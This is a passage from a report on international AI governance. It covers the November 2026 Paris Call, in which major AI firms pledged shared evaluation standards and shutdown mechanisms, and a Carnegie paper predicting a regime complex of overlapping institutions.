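The Paris Call of November 2026 could be an early step in such a sequence. According to the Élysée, its signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared technical standards and tools. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed it and promised shutdown mechanisms, but that the French group CeSIA said it lacked teeth. Governments could later write those promises into law or a treaty, or cite them as a reason not to.

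### Several overlapping bodies

Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicts that AI will be governed by a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions with different members and no central authority, rather than by a single form of institution. Climate change is already governed this way. The institutions would build scientific understanding, set standards, share the benefits of AI and protect collective security. The paper predicts that most early rules will be voluntary and that some will later become binding law.

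By December 2026 there were candidate institutions for the first three jobs. The UN had its scientific panel, the institutes and the OECD worked on standards, and China's WAICO offered technology to developing countries. For security, the main new arrangement was the incident channel between Washington and Beijing, which no other government could use. No institution was responsible for inspecting dangerous training runs.

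The Carnegie paper also warned that a country unhappy with one forum could move to another or start its own. WAICO and the American-led Pax Silica both began after the paper appeared. Countries can belong to several such bodies at once, but a safety rule in one is much weaker if a developer or government can get the same chips, models and customers through another.
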